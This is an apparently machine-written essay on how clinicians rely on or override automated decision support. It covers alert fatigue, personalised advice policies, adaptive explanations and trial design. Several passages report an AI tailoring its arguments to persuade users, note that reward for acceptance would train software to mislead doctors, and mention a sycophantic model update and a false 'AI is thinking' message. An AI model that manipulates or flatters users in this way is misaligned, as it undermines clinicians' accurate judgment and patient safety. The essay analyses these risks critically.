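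Evidence on whether doctors become desensitised to alerts over time is mixed. Ancker and colleagues found an early peak followed by a decline for only one of six new reminders, which was for flu vaccination and therefore seasonal. But *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 993 doctors for 18 months after a Seoul hospital introduced a new records system, and found that override rates began to rise after a year. The average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve, and the increase for the middle half of doctors ranged from 1.5 to 9.3 points. A doctor whose rate rises by five points in her second year may therefore have changed no more than her colleagues.

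Overriding can also become a habit. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied an alert at a Singapore hospital campus that asked whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. It reappeared whenever a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone either ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it. The 1,152 physicians dismissed 91% of 66,049 alerts, mostly within three seconds. Wang and colleagues modelled the strength of each physician's habit with a simple rule:

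new habit strength = old strength + α × (latest action − old strength)

The latest action is 1 for a dismissal and 0 for anything else, and α sets how quickly habit strength changes. With α at 0.1, a doctor whose habit strength starts at 0 reaches 0.65 after dismissing ten alerts in a row, and acting on the next alert lowers it only to 0.59. Stronger habits were associated with more dismissals at every rank, from interns to specialists, but this doesn't prove that habit caused the dismissals. If it did, a doctor who works in a setting with many useless alerts could develop a lasting tendency to dismiss alerts and take it to her next job.

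Under time pressure, clinicians are likely to choose whichever response is quickest. In Singapore that was dismissing the alert, because any other response meant giving a reason or writing an order. Where accepting is quicker, the same pressure would lead them to accept. Their response also depends on when the alert appears. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) typically dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a chart for another purpose.

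### Rank, local norms and fear of blame

Seniority has no consistent effect on overrides. In the Seoul emergency department, residents overrode 64% of alerts and faculty 56%. But residents received nine tenths of the alerts, and some were probably entering orders that a senior doctor had chosen, in which case the decision logged as the resident's was someone else's. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which senior doctors read only 17% of their alerts and junior doctors 78%, and two studies in which seniority made no difference to overrides.

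A clinician's rank may affect what they do after overriding an alert more than it affects the override itself. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, reviewers checked whether clinicians who had overridden an alert for a good reason then carried out their plan for managing the risk. Going by the published counts, staff physicians did so 47% of the time and the other clinicians 75%.

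Colleagues also influence one another's views of software. *Testing normalization process theory in a randomized trial of mental health clinics* (2026) surveyed 144 clinicians at 19 clinics that were introducing a digital system for tracking patients' progress. Differences between clinics accounted for 31% to 40% of the variation in clinicians' views. The survey measured opinions rather than behaviour, and some clinics received extra help introducing the system, which may have increased the differences. Views can also vary widely within a setting. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, which draws on interviews and published research, describes clinicians in emergency triage as more polarised than others, either strongly for AI or strongly against it.

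Fear of liability can make clinicians more or less likely to follow automated advice. If a doctor overrides a warning and the patient comes to harm, the log will show that she was warned, so she may accept advice she considers second best. If the software recommends an unusual treatment, she may reject good advice because she doubts that "the computer suggested it" would protect her in court. Health Education England reports a proposal to record the clinician's first assessment, the AI's prediction and the final decision, partly for use in investigations and legal proceedings. Its proposers expect this to make clinicians think harder, but it might also teach them that disagreeing with the machine is risky. None of the override studies described here measured this fear, so its size is a guess. But a hospital's policy on blame applies to everyone who works there, so it could shift all their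 override rates together.

A hospital that lists its heaviest overriders will pick out many clinicians who override because they have bad alerts, long-standing patients or a rushed shift. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (2020) describes a model for identifying the physicians and departments that override most often. Such a model can be accurate without showing whether the physician or the department causes the overrides.

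### A term for each cause

The usual remedy is a statistical model that estimates the causes together:

log-odds of an override = baseline + clinician + site + alert type

The baseline is the log-odds for an average clinician, site and alert. The site term raises or lowers the log-odds for everyone who works at that site, the alert-type term does so for everyone who receives that type of alert, and the clinician term does so for one person wherever she works. Since each person's record is short, the clinician terms should also be shrunk towards zero, as described earlier for acceptance rates.

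To fit the model, the hospital needs a record of every alert that includes the clinician, the site, the type of alert and the response. It should count repeats of an alert for the same patient as a single decision, and add terms for the date, the severity of the patient's illness and the patient's previous use of the drug. The same types of alert must also appear at several sites. If only hospital A has allergy alerts, nobody can tell whether its staff override them because of the alerts or because of something else about the hospital.

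Above all, the data must include some clinicians who work at more than one site. Suppose each clinician works at only one site, and staff override 92% of alerts at site A and 50% at site B. The alerts at A may be worse, or its clinicians may be more sceptical. A model with a term for each site and each clinician cannot distinguish these explanations, however much data it is given, because adding 1 to A's site term and subtracting 1 from the term of every clinician there leaves all its predictions unchanged.

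The clinician who works at both hospitals has three times the odds of overriding an alert at A as at B (9 to 1 versus 3 to 1). Among her colleagues, the odds differ by a factor of 11.5 between the two hospitals. If her tendency is the same in both places, working at A multiplies anyone's odds by 3, and the rest of the gap must come from differences between the two staffs. The staff of A would then override 79% of alerts if they moved to B, compared with 50% for the staff already there. On this reading, she looks accepting of alerts at A only because her colleagues there are so sceptical.

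But she may be the exception. If twenty other clinicians worked at both hospitals, and their odds were on average 11.5 times as high at A, the hospitals would account for the whole gap. She would then really be more sceptical than her peers at B and about average at A, so a single clinician term could not describe her. The model would need an extra term for each combination of clinician and site, and estimating those terms would take much more data.

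Trainees who rotate between departments on a fixed schedule are the best source of such data. Doctors who choose their own moves may pick hospitals whose software they like, or move because they have changed. Trainees also gain experience between placements, so some should go from department A to department B and others from B to A.

### Whether reliance carries over to other tasks and systems

If reliance is a general trait, a clinician who is more sceptical of one system than her peers are should also be more sceptical of another. Her override rates can differ greatly between the two systems, as long as she ranks about the same among her peers on both.

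The strongest evidence for stable differences comes from Singapore. After allowing for rank, specialty, ward type and patient characteristics, Wang and colleagues attributed 72% of the unexplained variation in dismissals to differences between physicians. This very large share counts against the idea that the setting explains everything. However, the alert recurred more than 30 times per patient on average, so a doctor's opinion about a few catheters could look like a general tendency. The study also covered a single alert on a single campus, so it can show that physicians differ consistently in how they respond to that alert, but not whether they would differ in the same way with another.

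Propensity to trust technology is general by definition, and it only slightly predicted the dermatologists' reliance in Küper and colleagues' experiment. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) found an even weaker link between doctors' attitudes to AI and their reliance on it. Doctors answered four questions about their enthusiasm for AI, then chose doses of fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The more enthusiastic doctors chose doses slightly closer to the AI's, but the correlations were only about 0.08 and not statistically significant.

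Swaroop and colleagues argue that a system must relearn a person's over-reliance for each new task. They expect it to depend on the task, the form of the assistance and how the person feels that day. In their experiments, over-reliance was somewhat steady within a session, but they used only one task, so they did not test whether it carries over to another. People used the AI's recommendation differently if they had always seen it first than if they had seen a mixture of formats. Even within one task, past experience with the software seems to change how people use it.

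Ancker and colleagues' data come closer to testing whether the tendency belongs to the clinician, because the same clinicians received two kinds of alert. Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts (0.9% and 0.2%), but the two groups accepted reminders at nearly the same rate (22.7% and 21.0%). If nurse practitioners were generally more willing to follow software, they should have accepted more of both. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may defer on drugs because they have less training in pharmacology. However, both drug-alert rates are tiny, and comparing professions cannot show whether individuals who accepted more drug alerts than their peers also accepted more reminders.

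Changing how advice is presented may be enough to change how much clinicians rely on it. Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, had eight practitioners diagnose balance disorders with one of two versions of a program. Those who saw fuller explanations trusted the program more and tended to over-rely on it, while those who saw less detailed ones relied too much on themselves. The study is too small to provide more than a hint, but a software update that adds explanations could plausibly make a clinician's old profile obsolete.

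The evidence leans towards learning afresh for each product, mainly because none of these studies measured the same individuals' reliance on two products. All of the results are consistent with a weak general trait, but also with clinicians having no general trait and each forming separate habits for each kind of alert.

### Carrying a profile to a new job or product

A raw override rate should never travel with a clinician. A rheumatologist who overrides 57% of painkiller warnings is typical of her specialty, but in an emergency department where colleagues override 4%, software that kept her old rate would treat her as an extreme sceptic. Her difference from her peers is a better thing to carry, and even that needs discounting. If clinicians vary equally on both products, the best guess is

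expected difference on the new product = r × difference on the old product

where r is the correlation between clinicians' differences on the two. Take the clinician who is 1.10 above her peers at hospital B, and suppose B buys a new product whose alerts her colleagues override half the time. If r is 1, she should override 75% of its alerts. If r is 0.3, she should override 58%, and if r is 0, she should override 50% like everyone else. Since r is unknown for most pairs of products, a cautious developer would start near zero and let her first few dozen responses to the new product replace the guess. An update that changes the advice or its presentation calls for the same discount.

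Often the software cannot separate a clinician's own tendency from the effect of her setting, because she has worked in only one place or has just arrived. It should then treat her as typical of that setting and report high uncertainty about her own tendency. If nearly everyone on her ward overrides an alert, the hospital should examine the alert before questioning her judgment.

The hospital can also get better evidence by giving clinicians from several departments the same simulated cases with the same advice. Any differences in how the clinicians respond then cannot come from their patients or their alerts, although habits they learned on their own wards may still affect their responses.

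Meanwhile, the software should favour changes that would help whether the clinician is sceptical or overloaded, such as removing repeated alerts about a risk she has already considered. Hiding alerts because she seems to ignore them is much riskier, since a month of false alarms may explain that pattern.

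## Fitting the support to the clinician

Once a hospital has estimated a clinician's tendency to trust or distrust automated advice, it has to decide how to adapt the software to her. A doctor who accepts nearly all advice needs different help from one who rejects nearly all of it, and a change that helps one may harm the other. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly on laypeople. Of the experiments described here, only some of those testing explanations included doctors.

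### What the software can change

| Change | Failure it addresses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Show advice after the clinician's own answer | Accepting advice without thinking about the case first | Takes longer and may cause under-reliance |
| Show advice only on request | Accepting advice without thinking about the case first | People who need advice may not ask |
| Explain without recommending | Accepting a recommendation without weighing the reasons | The clinician may draw the wrong conclusion |
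| Withhold advice that is likely to be wrong | Over-reliance | Some of the withheld advice will be right |
| Give reasons for the advice | Under-reliance | Makes wrong advice more convincing |
| Give reasons against the advice | Over-reliance | Makes right advice less convincing |
| Make the clinician wait before deciding | Accepting advice too quickly | Costs time even when the advice is right |
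| Raise the threshold for an alert | Ignoring alerts after too many false alarms | Misses more patients who are ill |
| Change the tone | Disliking or misunderstanding the software | May please people without improving their decisions |

Suppose a program classifies a mole as a probable melanoma. It could have the dermatologist enter a diagnosis before showing its result, highlight the irregular border without naming a disease, or show the melanoma result with a note that an irritated mole can look similar.

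Cognitive forcing measures make people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first or making them wait. The people who most need these measures may benefit least from them. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which cognitive forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more than people with a low one.

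The best alert threshold may differ from one clinician to another. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. At a low threshold, a program flags 18 of them and 180 healthy patients, and at a higher threshold it flags 14 of them and 50 healthy patients. A doctor tired of false alarms might act on a quarter of the alerts at the low threshold and half at the higher one. With the higher threshold, she would treat 7 of the patients with sepsis instead of 4 or 5, while a colleague who acts on every alert would treat 14 instead of 18. None of the experiments below varied a threshold in this way, so the idea remains untested.

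### Withholding advice from over-reliers

In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 526 laypeople treated fictional aliens for 20 minutes. After two probe questions, the software classified each participant as an over-relier or not. For the rest of the session, it used one of four policies, or rules for choosing what help to give.

Swaroop and colleagues built the personalised policy from an earlier group's results. For each combination of person, puzzle difficulty and AI uncertainty, they chose the form of help that had produced the most accurate answers, or the quickest form if accuracy was similar.

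| Participant | AI certain, easy puzzle | AI certain, hard puzzle | AI uncertain, any puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-relier | Advice first | Advice first | No advice |
| Not an over-relier | Advice after own answer | Advice first | Advice first |

They compared this policy with three others. One gave each participant the rules meant for the opposite group, another always showed advice first, and the third chose at random between showing advice first, showing it after and not showing it. Participants scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for the second best and 0 for a wrong one. The AI averaged about 0.70, and the table shows how far above or below that participants scored.

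| Policy | Over-reliers' score relative to the AI | Seconds per puzzle | Others' score relative to the AI | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | +0.03 | 32.5 | +0.05 | 50.6 |
| Opposite group's rules | −0.03 | 37.5 | +0.08 | 39.8 |
| Advice always first | −0.03 | 31.0 | +0.09 | 43.5 |
| Random mixture | −0.10 | 39.1 | +0.09 | 48.6 |

Over-reliers scored significantly higher with the personalised policy than with any of the other three. The remaining participants scored about the same with all four policies, but were slower with the personalised one than with two of the others. Across all participants, the personalised policy did not significantly improve scores.

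The gain for over-reliers depended on knowing when the AI was wrong, which a hospital would not know. Swaroop and colleagues counted the AI as uncertain whenever its advice was wrong, and as certain whenever its advice was best or second best, so the over-reliers' policy showed all the good advice and hid all the wrong advice. This policy differed from always showing advice first only on the one puzzle in five where the AI was wrong. Its whole advantage of 0.06 must therefore come, directly or indirectly, from hiding wrong advice. Scoring an extra 0.3 on each of those puzzles would be enough to produce that advantage.

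Real software is sometimes wrong when its confidence is high and right when its confidence is low, so hiding its less confident advice would leave some errors visible and remove some good suggestions. The experiment shows, unsurprisingly, that people who over-rely on advice benefit when wrong advice is removed, but not how much they would benefit from a realistic estimate of uncertainty.

The experiment also gives little reason to replace the probes with a questionnaire. The differences in need for cognition and openness found in the first experiment were not significant in this larger one. Over-reliers scored significantly lower on actively open-minded thinking, but Swaroop and colleagues had not measured this before, and the result deserves another test.

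### Learning a policy from data

Buçinca and colleagues also tried to find the best help for each situation, but they used need for cognition, measured with four questions, instead of probes. Their participants, again laypeople, chose which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person. One of these, Daniel, wants to become more flexible and lose weight, so yoga and pilates suit him better than running and skipping. A specialist in exercise science had set the right answers. When the AI recommended the wrong set, it gave a true but unhelpful reason, such as that running would take Daniel's maximum effort.

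The researchers chose the help with a five-step procedure that used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward.

1. They described each situation, called a state, by five facts: whether the person's need for cognition was high or low, which of four topics decided the case (such as safety), whether the AI was right, how well the person had done on that topic so far, and how well they had done on three questions at the start. This gave 64 possible states.
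2. They listed four actions: no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, and the same help on request.
3. They defined the reward as a right answer now, a right answer later without help, or a mixture of the two.
4. They gave 142 people varied help on 24 questions each and recorded the results.
5. The program used these records to estimate the value of each action in each state, and the policy was to take the action with the highest value.

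The estimates came from Q-learning, which repeatedly applies this rule to the recorded decisions:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next state − old value)

α sets how far each result moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. To improve immediate accuracy, Buçinca and colleagues set γ to 0, which removed the next state from the formula. If an action's value is 0.60 and α is 0.1, a right answer raises the value to 0.64 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.54. The value therefore approaches the share of answers that people got right with that help in that state. To improve learning, the researchers set γ to 0.99, which gives later rewards nearly full weight.

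The 142 people made 3,408 decisions with or without help, which is only about 13 for each of the 256 combinations of state and action. An accuracy rate based on 13 decisions has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so some of the program's choices must have been due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues then tested the policies on new people. In the first experiment, with 316 participants, people answered more questions correctly with the policy for accuracy than when they were always shown a recommendation and an explanation, whether their need for cognition was high or low. Those with a high need for cognition answered 75% of questions correctly with this policy and 59% unaided, while the AI was right 71% of the time. In the second experiment, with 964 participants, the same kind of policy also did better than both showing explanations alone and choosing the help at random.

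Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from the policy designed for learning than from the one designed for accuracy, but the second experiment did not replicate this. Even in the first experiment, people did not learn significantly more from the learning policy than from constant recommendations. This is disappointing for hospitals that train junior doctors, because support that improves their diagnoses may not make them better at diagnosing without it.

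These experiments share the main weakness of Swaroop and colleagues' study. In the preprint, the program's input included whether the AI was right, a simplification that Buçinca and colleagues concede is unrealistic. The best policy for accuracy mostly showed correct recommendations and gave no help when the AI was wrong. Harvard's engineering school, in its account of a later journal version, describes the system as considering how confident the AI is.

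This makes the comparison with the AI's 71% unfair. Each question had only two possible answers, so a program that can detect a wrong recommendation can recommend the other answer and be right every time. Or it could have shown all the right recommendations and withheld the wrong ones, leaving people to answer those questions alone. Anyone who followed every recommendation shown and got 59% of the remaining questions right would have scored 88% overall.

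Need for cognition also seems to have contributed little to accuracy, since the policies for accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.10). The policies for learning differed significantly (p = 0.002), with explanations alone and help on request appearing more often for people with a low need for cognition. These people rarely requested help, so they often answered alone under "help on request", which may be why it seemed to teach them more.

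### Learning about one person at a time

A hospital could instead start with no fixed policy and learn which help suits each clinician as she works. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Modiste, a tool that does this with a contextual bandit. The term "bandit" comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to try each often enough to find the best one without wasting too many coins on the others. A contextual bandit also takes the situation into account, so it might learn that a doctor benefits from advice about hearts but does better alone on lungs.

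Modiste chose between kinds of support, such as expert consensus and a language model's prediction, on image and language tasks. In simulations, Bhatt and colleagues identified which patterns of expertise make a personal policy better than one policy for the whole population. They report that experiments with people also supported the method's practical value.

This approach is limited by the number of cases it needs. If a doctor is right 75% of the time with one kind of help and 80% with another, a conventional test would need about 1,100 decisions with each kind to detect the difference reliably. If the rates were 60% and 80%, it would need about 80 with each. A bandit can start using the better option more often before the evidence is conclusive, but it will still often pick the worse one when the options are close. Learning what each clinician needs is therefore most promising where the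 same person's needs differ greatly from one kind of case to another.

The method also requires knowing whether each decision was right, and in medicine that may take months to find out. Srinivasan and Thomason object that the method assumes a person will keep responding to the same form of support in the same way. If a clinician follows wrong advice from the software twice on Monday, on Tuesday she may reject the kind of advice that helped her the week before.

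### Responding to trust from case to case

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the software add reasons for its advice when a person's latest trust rating was 4 or below on the scale from 0 to 10, and reasons against it when the rating was 9 or 10. They tested this rule with laypeople answering science questions (30 per condition) and doctors diagnosing simulated patients (20 per condition). The laypeople worked with either an AI whose stated confidence matched its accuracy or an overconfident one, while the doctors worked only with the first kind.

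One patient was a seven-year-old boy with a fever, a recent cold and a hoarse voice. The AI diagnosed acute laryngitis, an inflammation of the voice box. For a doctor with low trust, the software would add that hoarseness is a typical sign of laryngitis. For a doctor with high trust, it would add that pain in the right tonsil might point to tonsillitis or another throat infection.

The table shows the range of effects across the three groups, compared with people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Total inappropriate reliance is the over-reliance rate plus the under-reliance rate. All figures cover only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

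| Added explanation | Reliance error it targeted | Total inappropriate reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the advice, at low trust | Under-reliance 13% to 31% lower | 9% to 38% lower | 10% to 19% higher |
| Reasons against the advice, at high trust | Over-reliance 10% to 23% lower | 19% to 36% lower | 8% to 20% higher |

Both kinds of explanation helped doctors as well as laypeople. Giving reasons for the advice helped most when the AI was overconfident, but that condition included no doctors, so the 38% reduction probably doesn't apply to them. Switching between the two kinds within a session, depending on the person's trust, worked better than using either alone, both for doctors and for laypeople with the well-calibrated AI.

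Showing the explanations on every case was less useful. Doctors made less accurate final decisions when they always saw reasons for the advice. Laypeople with the overconfident AI who always saw reasons against the advice did worse at moments of high trust than with no explanation. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people stop reading explanations closely when they always appear.

These rules decided when to help without using the correct answer, unlike the two policies that hid wrong advice. GPT-4o had written reasons for and against every possible answer in advance, so the explanations must have worked mainly by making people reconsider or by reminding them of facts they had overlooked. Not relying on the correct answer makes the test more realistic, but it also meant that the software showed persuasive arguments for wrong diagnoses when a doctor's trust was low. A language model can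 also invent a detail in such an argument, and a busy doctor may not check it.

Some of the improvement may have come from the time people took. When the software added reasons for its advice, participants had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tested pauses without explanations in a separate experiment with laypeople, and found that a 10-second wait after the advice reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, showing a message for 10 seconds claiming that the AI was thinking did not help. The message was untrue, because the AI did no extra work during the wait, so a hospital should not copy it even if a larger study finds a benefit.

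The size of the effects is also uncertain because the explanations could change people's trust. Suppose good explanations quickly raise the trust ratings of the most easily persuaded doctors above 4. Only the most stubborn doctors would remain in the low-trust group, while the low-trust group in the comparison condition would still contain both kinds, so the two groups would no longer be alike. Comparing all the cases in each condition avoids this problem. The explanations still helped in nearly every such comparison, but the improvements from reasons against the advice were smaller, and Srinivasan and Thomason tested significance only for the moments of low or high trust.

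They also ran the experiment with a real language model, the fairly small LLaMA-3.1-8B. Thirty laypeople used the adaptive version and another 30 did not. The model answered each question ten times, with reasoning, and the software recommended the most common answer. When a participant's trust was low, the software showed reasoning that supported this answer. When trust was high, it showed reasoning for the other answer, if any of the ten attempts had chosen it.

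| Moment | Measure | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | Under-reliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| High trust | Over-reliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Low or high trust | Final accuracy | 58.4% | 67.8% |

An advantage of this version over the reasons that GPT-4o wrote in advance is that users see an argument against the advice only when the model's ten attempts disagree. Seeing one therefore gives them some indication of how uncertain the advice is. But a model can give the same wrong answer ten times, and a trusting user then gets no warning.

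The evidence for doctors is promising but comes from small groups working on invented patients. A hospital would seldom get a trust rating or learn the right diagnosis after every case. High trust is also sometimes appropriate. If a program is much more accurate than the doctor, giving her reasons to doubt it could make her decisions worse, so the rule should also depend on how good the advice is.

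### Adapting to persuade or please

Software can use a tone a clinician likes, or arguments that fit her values, so that she uses it more often or rates it more highly, rather than to make her more accurate. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) compared these two kinds of personalisation in an experiment with 240 people.

Participants ranked three anonymous pharmaceutical stocks as investments, discussed them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and then ranked them again. The researchers assigned the AI's ranking beforehand, regardless of the participant's own. The AI matched its conversational style to some participants' personalities, framed its arguments around other participants' circumstances and values, and did both or neither for the rest. The recommendation and the evidence for it stayed the same throughout.

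Tailored arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). People noticed that the AI had influenced them more, but did not rate it detectably more correct, trustworthy or likeable. Matching the tone to their personality had no reliable effect on their rankings or ratings.

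The stocks had no correct order, so moving towards the AI was neither a mistake nor an improvement. Some clinical decisions also have no single correct answer, such as choosing between an operation and long-term medication when both are reasonable. A program that tailored its arguments to each surgeon could shift many of those decisions, and satisfaction surveys would not reveal it. In an exploratory analysis, people who knew less about investing seemed easier to sway, so particular caution is needed with trainees.

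Where there is a right answer, tailored arguments could do measurable harm. Suppose that with neutral advice a doctor responds like the discerning clinician described earlier, who accepts 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice. With tailored arguments, she responds like the trusting clinician, who accepts 95% and 85%. If the software is right 80% of the time and each case has two possible answers, tailoring raises her acceptance rate from 78% to 93% but lowers the number of decisions she gets right from 860 to 790 in every 1,000.

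A bandit or reinforcement-learning program would therefore learn to give this doctor neutral advice if it were rewarded for right decisions. If it were rewarded when she accepted its advice, it would learn to tailor the arguments, even though nobody had told it to mislead her. Rewarding thumbs-up ratings carries a similar risk, as the sycophantic update to GPT-4o showed.

Support that people like can still help them. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, participants who were not over-reliers rated the AI most helpful when it used the over-reliers' rules, which let them work quickly without a significant loss of accuracy. Such ratings can help identify software that wastes clinicians' time, provided someone also checks whether the decisions were right.

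### Whether one good design would do as well

A hospital might reasonably ask why it should adapt decision support to individuals instead of giving everyone one good design. Several of the results above support this objection. In Swaroop and colleagues' study, participants who were not over-reliers did at least as well, and worked faster, with the rules meant for over-reliers. The published averages imply that if everyone had received those rules, they would have scored about 0.06 above the AI and taken 36 seconds per puzzle, compared with the 0.04 and 42 seconds achieved with the personalised policy.

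That policy would have hidden wrong advice from everyone. Buçinca and colleagues' policies for accuracy also changed little with need for cognition. The researchers did not test a learned policy that ignored need for cognition, so their experiments show that varying the help from case to case is beneficial, but not that fitting it to the person adds any further benefit.

Even Srinivasan and Thomason's rule was the same for everyone, since the same trust ratings always triggered the same explanations. It adjusted to a person's current trust and did not need an estimate of their lasting disposition. It worked better than constant explanations, so one fixed screen for every case may not be enough, but one well-designed rule for all clinicians might be.

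The case for treating clinicians differently is stronger when the software cannot identify exactly which advice is wrong. Suppose it gives 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 800 are right, and its confidence is low for 60% of the wrong advice and 15% of the right advice. The trusting and discerning clinicians respond to advice as before, and each is right 75% of the time without it. They would make the following numbers of right decisions.

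| Clinician | All advice shown | All wrong advice withheld | Low-confidence advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 790 | 910 | 838 |
| Discerning | 860 | 870 | 848 |

Withholding all the wrong advice helps both clinicians, which is close to what happened in the experiments with aliens. Withholding low-confidence advice still helps the trusting clinician, but it harms the discerning one, because she loses 120 correct pieces of advice and was already rejecting most of the wrong ones. The best arrangement is to withhold low-confidence advice only from the trusting clinician.

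However, the benefit of this arrangement is small. It gives an average of 849 right decisions, compared with 843 if the hospital withholds low-confidence advice from both clinicians, and mistaking one kind of clinician for the other would lose some of those six extra decisions. The numbers are invented, and larger differences between clinicians would increase the gain. But the example shows why a hospital should compare a personal policy with the best common one, since beating a poor one, such as always showing advice first, is much weaker evidence that personalising helps.

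The evidence so far favours adapting support to the case and to the person's current trust over adapting it to their lasting disposition. Of these approaches, only adapting to current trust has been tested with doctors. None of these studies tested with clinicians whether a policy based on lasting disposition works better than an equally well-designed policy that is the same for everyone, so that question remains open.

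### How earlier support changes later reliance

A policy that adapts to a person may also change how that person uses the AI. Swaroop and colleagues looked at how participants who were not over-reliers used the AI in the second half of each experiment. In the first experiment, after everyone had seen a random mixture of help for ten minutes, these participants accepted 58% of second-best recommendations but only 22% of wrong ones. This suggests that they had learned to check whether a recommendation worked, but not whether there was a better one.

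In the second experiment, the software switched to its assigned policy after about six minutes. Participants who continued with the random mixture accepted 18% of wrong recommendations, while those with the personalised policy accepted 41%. Some people in the personalised group checked the advice, some ignored it and some accepted it almost regardless of whether it was right. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the switch came before these participants had learned to check. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so another experiment should test the explanation.

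The finding is a problem for a hospital that wants to personalise its decision support quickly. The hospital might use two probes to identify a careful doctor on her first day, then set the software to always show her its advice first because she seems able to handle it. She would get less practice in answering alone and could become less careful, which would make the original estimate wrong within a few months.

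Over-reliers did worst with the random mixture of formats, so starting everyone on a mixture is risky, even though it might teach people to check. A safer start would be to have each doctor practise on simulated cases, with advice sometimes before and sometimes after her own answer, and to show her the correct answers afterwards. The software should also record what kind of support she had on each case. Otherwise, if she starts accepting more advice, the hospital cannot tell whether her disposition has changed or the new format has made acceptance easier.

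## Testing and governing support that treats clinicians differently

Before a hospital gives clinicians different versions of its software, it should test whether the differences help. The main comparison should be with the best single design for everyone, for the reasons given in the last section. Researchers can also add a mismatched policy, which gives each clinician the help meant for the opposite type, as Swaroop and colleagues did in their second alien experiment.

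The earlier example, with equal numbers of trusting and discerning clinicians, shows what each comparison adds. The table gives correct decisions per 1,000 when the software withholds low-confidence advice from some, all or none of the clinicians.

| Policy | Trusting | Discerning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 838 (withheld) | 860 (shown) | 849 |
| Low-confidence advice withheld from everyone | 838 | 848 | 843 |
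| All advice shown to everyone | 790 | 860 | 825 |
| Mismatched | 790 (shown) | 848 (withheld) | 819 |

The gap of 30 decisions between the personalised and mismatched policies means that it matters which clinicians get which kind of help. But no hospital would choose the mismatched policy, so the practical benefit of personalising is the 6 decisions it gains over the best single design. A conventional test would need about 2,400 decisions under each policy to detect the larger gap reliably, and about 57,000 to detect the smaller one. A trial could therefore show that matching matters without showing that personalising is worthwhile.

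Researchers should use a pilot study to choose the best single design to compare with personalised support. If they choose whichever single design does best in the main trial, its result will probably be partly due to luck, and personalised support will look worse than it is. They should also test the mismatched policy only on simulated cases, because they expect it to make clinicians' decisions worse.

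### Assigning clinicians and counting their errors

Each clinician should keep the same policy throughout the trial, because a doctor who gets one kind of help with her first patient may carry the habit over to the next. This means randomising clinicians rather than patients, although randomising patients would be simpler. Where colleagues discuss their cases, it may be better to assign whole wards. Researchers also need to estimate each clinician's tendency to rely too much or too little on advice before the trial starts, including those who will get the common design, so that they can compare over-reliers under one policy with over-reliers under another.

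Randomising clinicians makes a trial larger, because one doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other and so provide less information than the same number from different doctors:

decisions needed = decisions needed if all were independent × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

Because one clinician's decisions tend to be alike, a trial needs 1 + (m − 1) × ICC times as many decisions as it would if they were all independent, where m is the number of decisions per clinician. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike one clinician's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different clinicians) to 1 (identical). Detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80% takes about 1,100 independent decisions per policy. If the ICC is 0.05 and each clinician makes 100 decisions, the trial needs about 6,500 decisions per policy, or 65 clinicians. With 1,000 decisions each, it still needs about 56 clinicians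 per policy, so a hospital with 20 doctors can't solve the problem by running the trial for longer.

The results should show over-reliance and under-reliance separately. Suppose that, in every 100 disagreements, a policy reduces the number of false sepsis warnings doctors accept from 15 to 5 but increases the number of true warnings they reject from 20 to 30. The total is still 35 mistakes, but ten patients avoid unnecessary antibiotics and ten others are left with untreated sepsis.

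Withholding advice also lowers over-reliance automatically, because doctors cannot accept advice they never see. To avoid crediting the policy for this, researchers should record what the software would have advised and count the cases in which the withheld advice was right and the doctor was wrong.

Good decisions don't always help patients, for example if the right treatment is unavailable. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 121 reported positive results, but most used short-term measures of task performance. Only 4 of the 26 studies of treatment decisions judged success by patients' clinical outcomes, and one of them was a randomised asthma trial that counted flare-ups.

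Even a large trial may find no effect on patients. If one wrong decision in ten causes harm, 6 more right decisions per 1,000 would prevent harm to less than one patient in 1,000. Measuring outcomes is still worthwhile to check for serious harm, such as cancers that doctors diagnosed late because the software had withheld a correct suggestion.

Finally, the trial should test clinicians without the software, on new cases, at the start and again after perhaps six and twelve months. Support that raises a doctor's accuracy today could leave her less able to work during an outage or to notice when the software is wrong. Strong and colleagues found that few studies mentioned this loss of skill and none had systematically followed clinicians forward in time to measure it.

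### When the label is wrong

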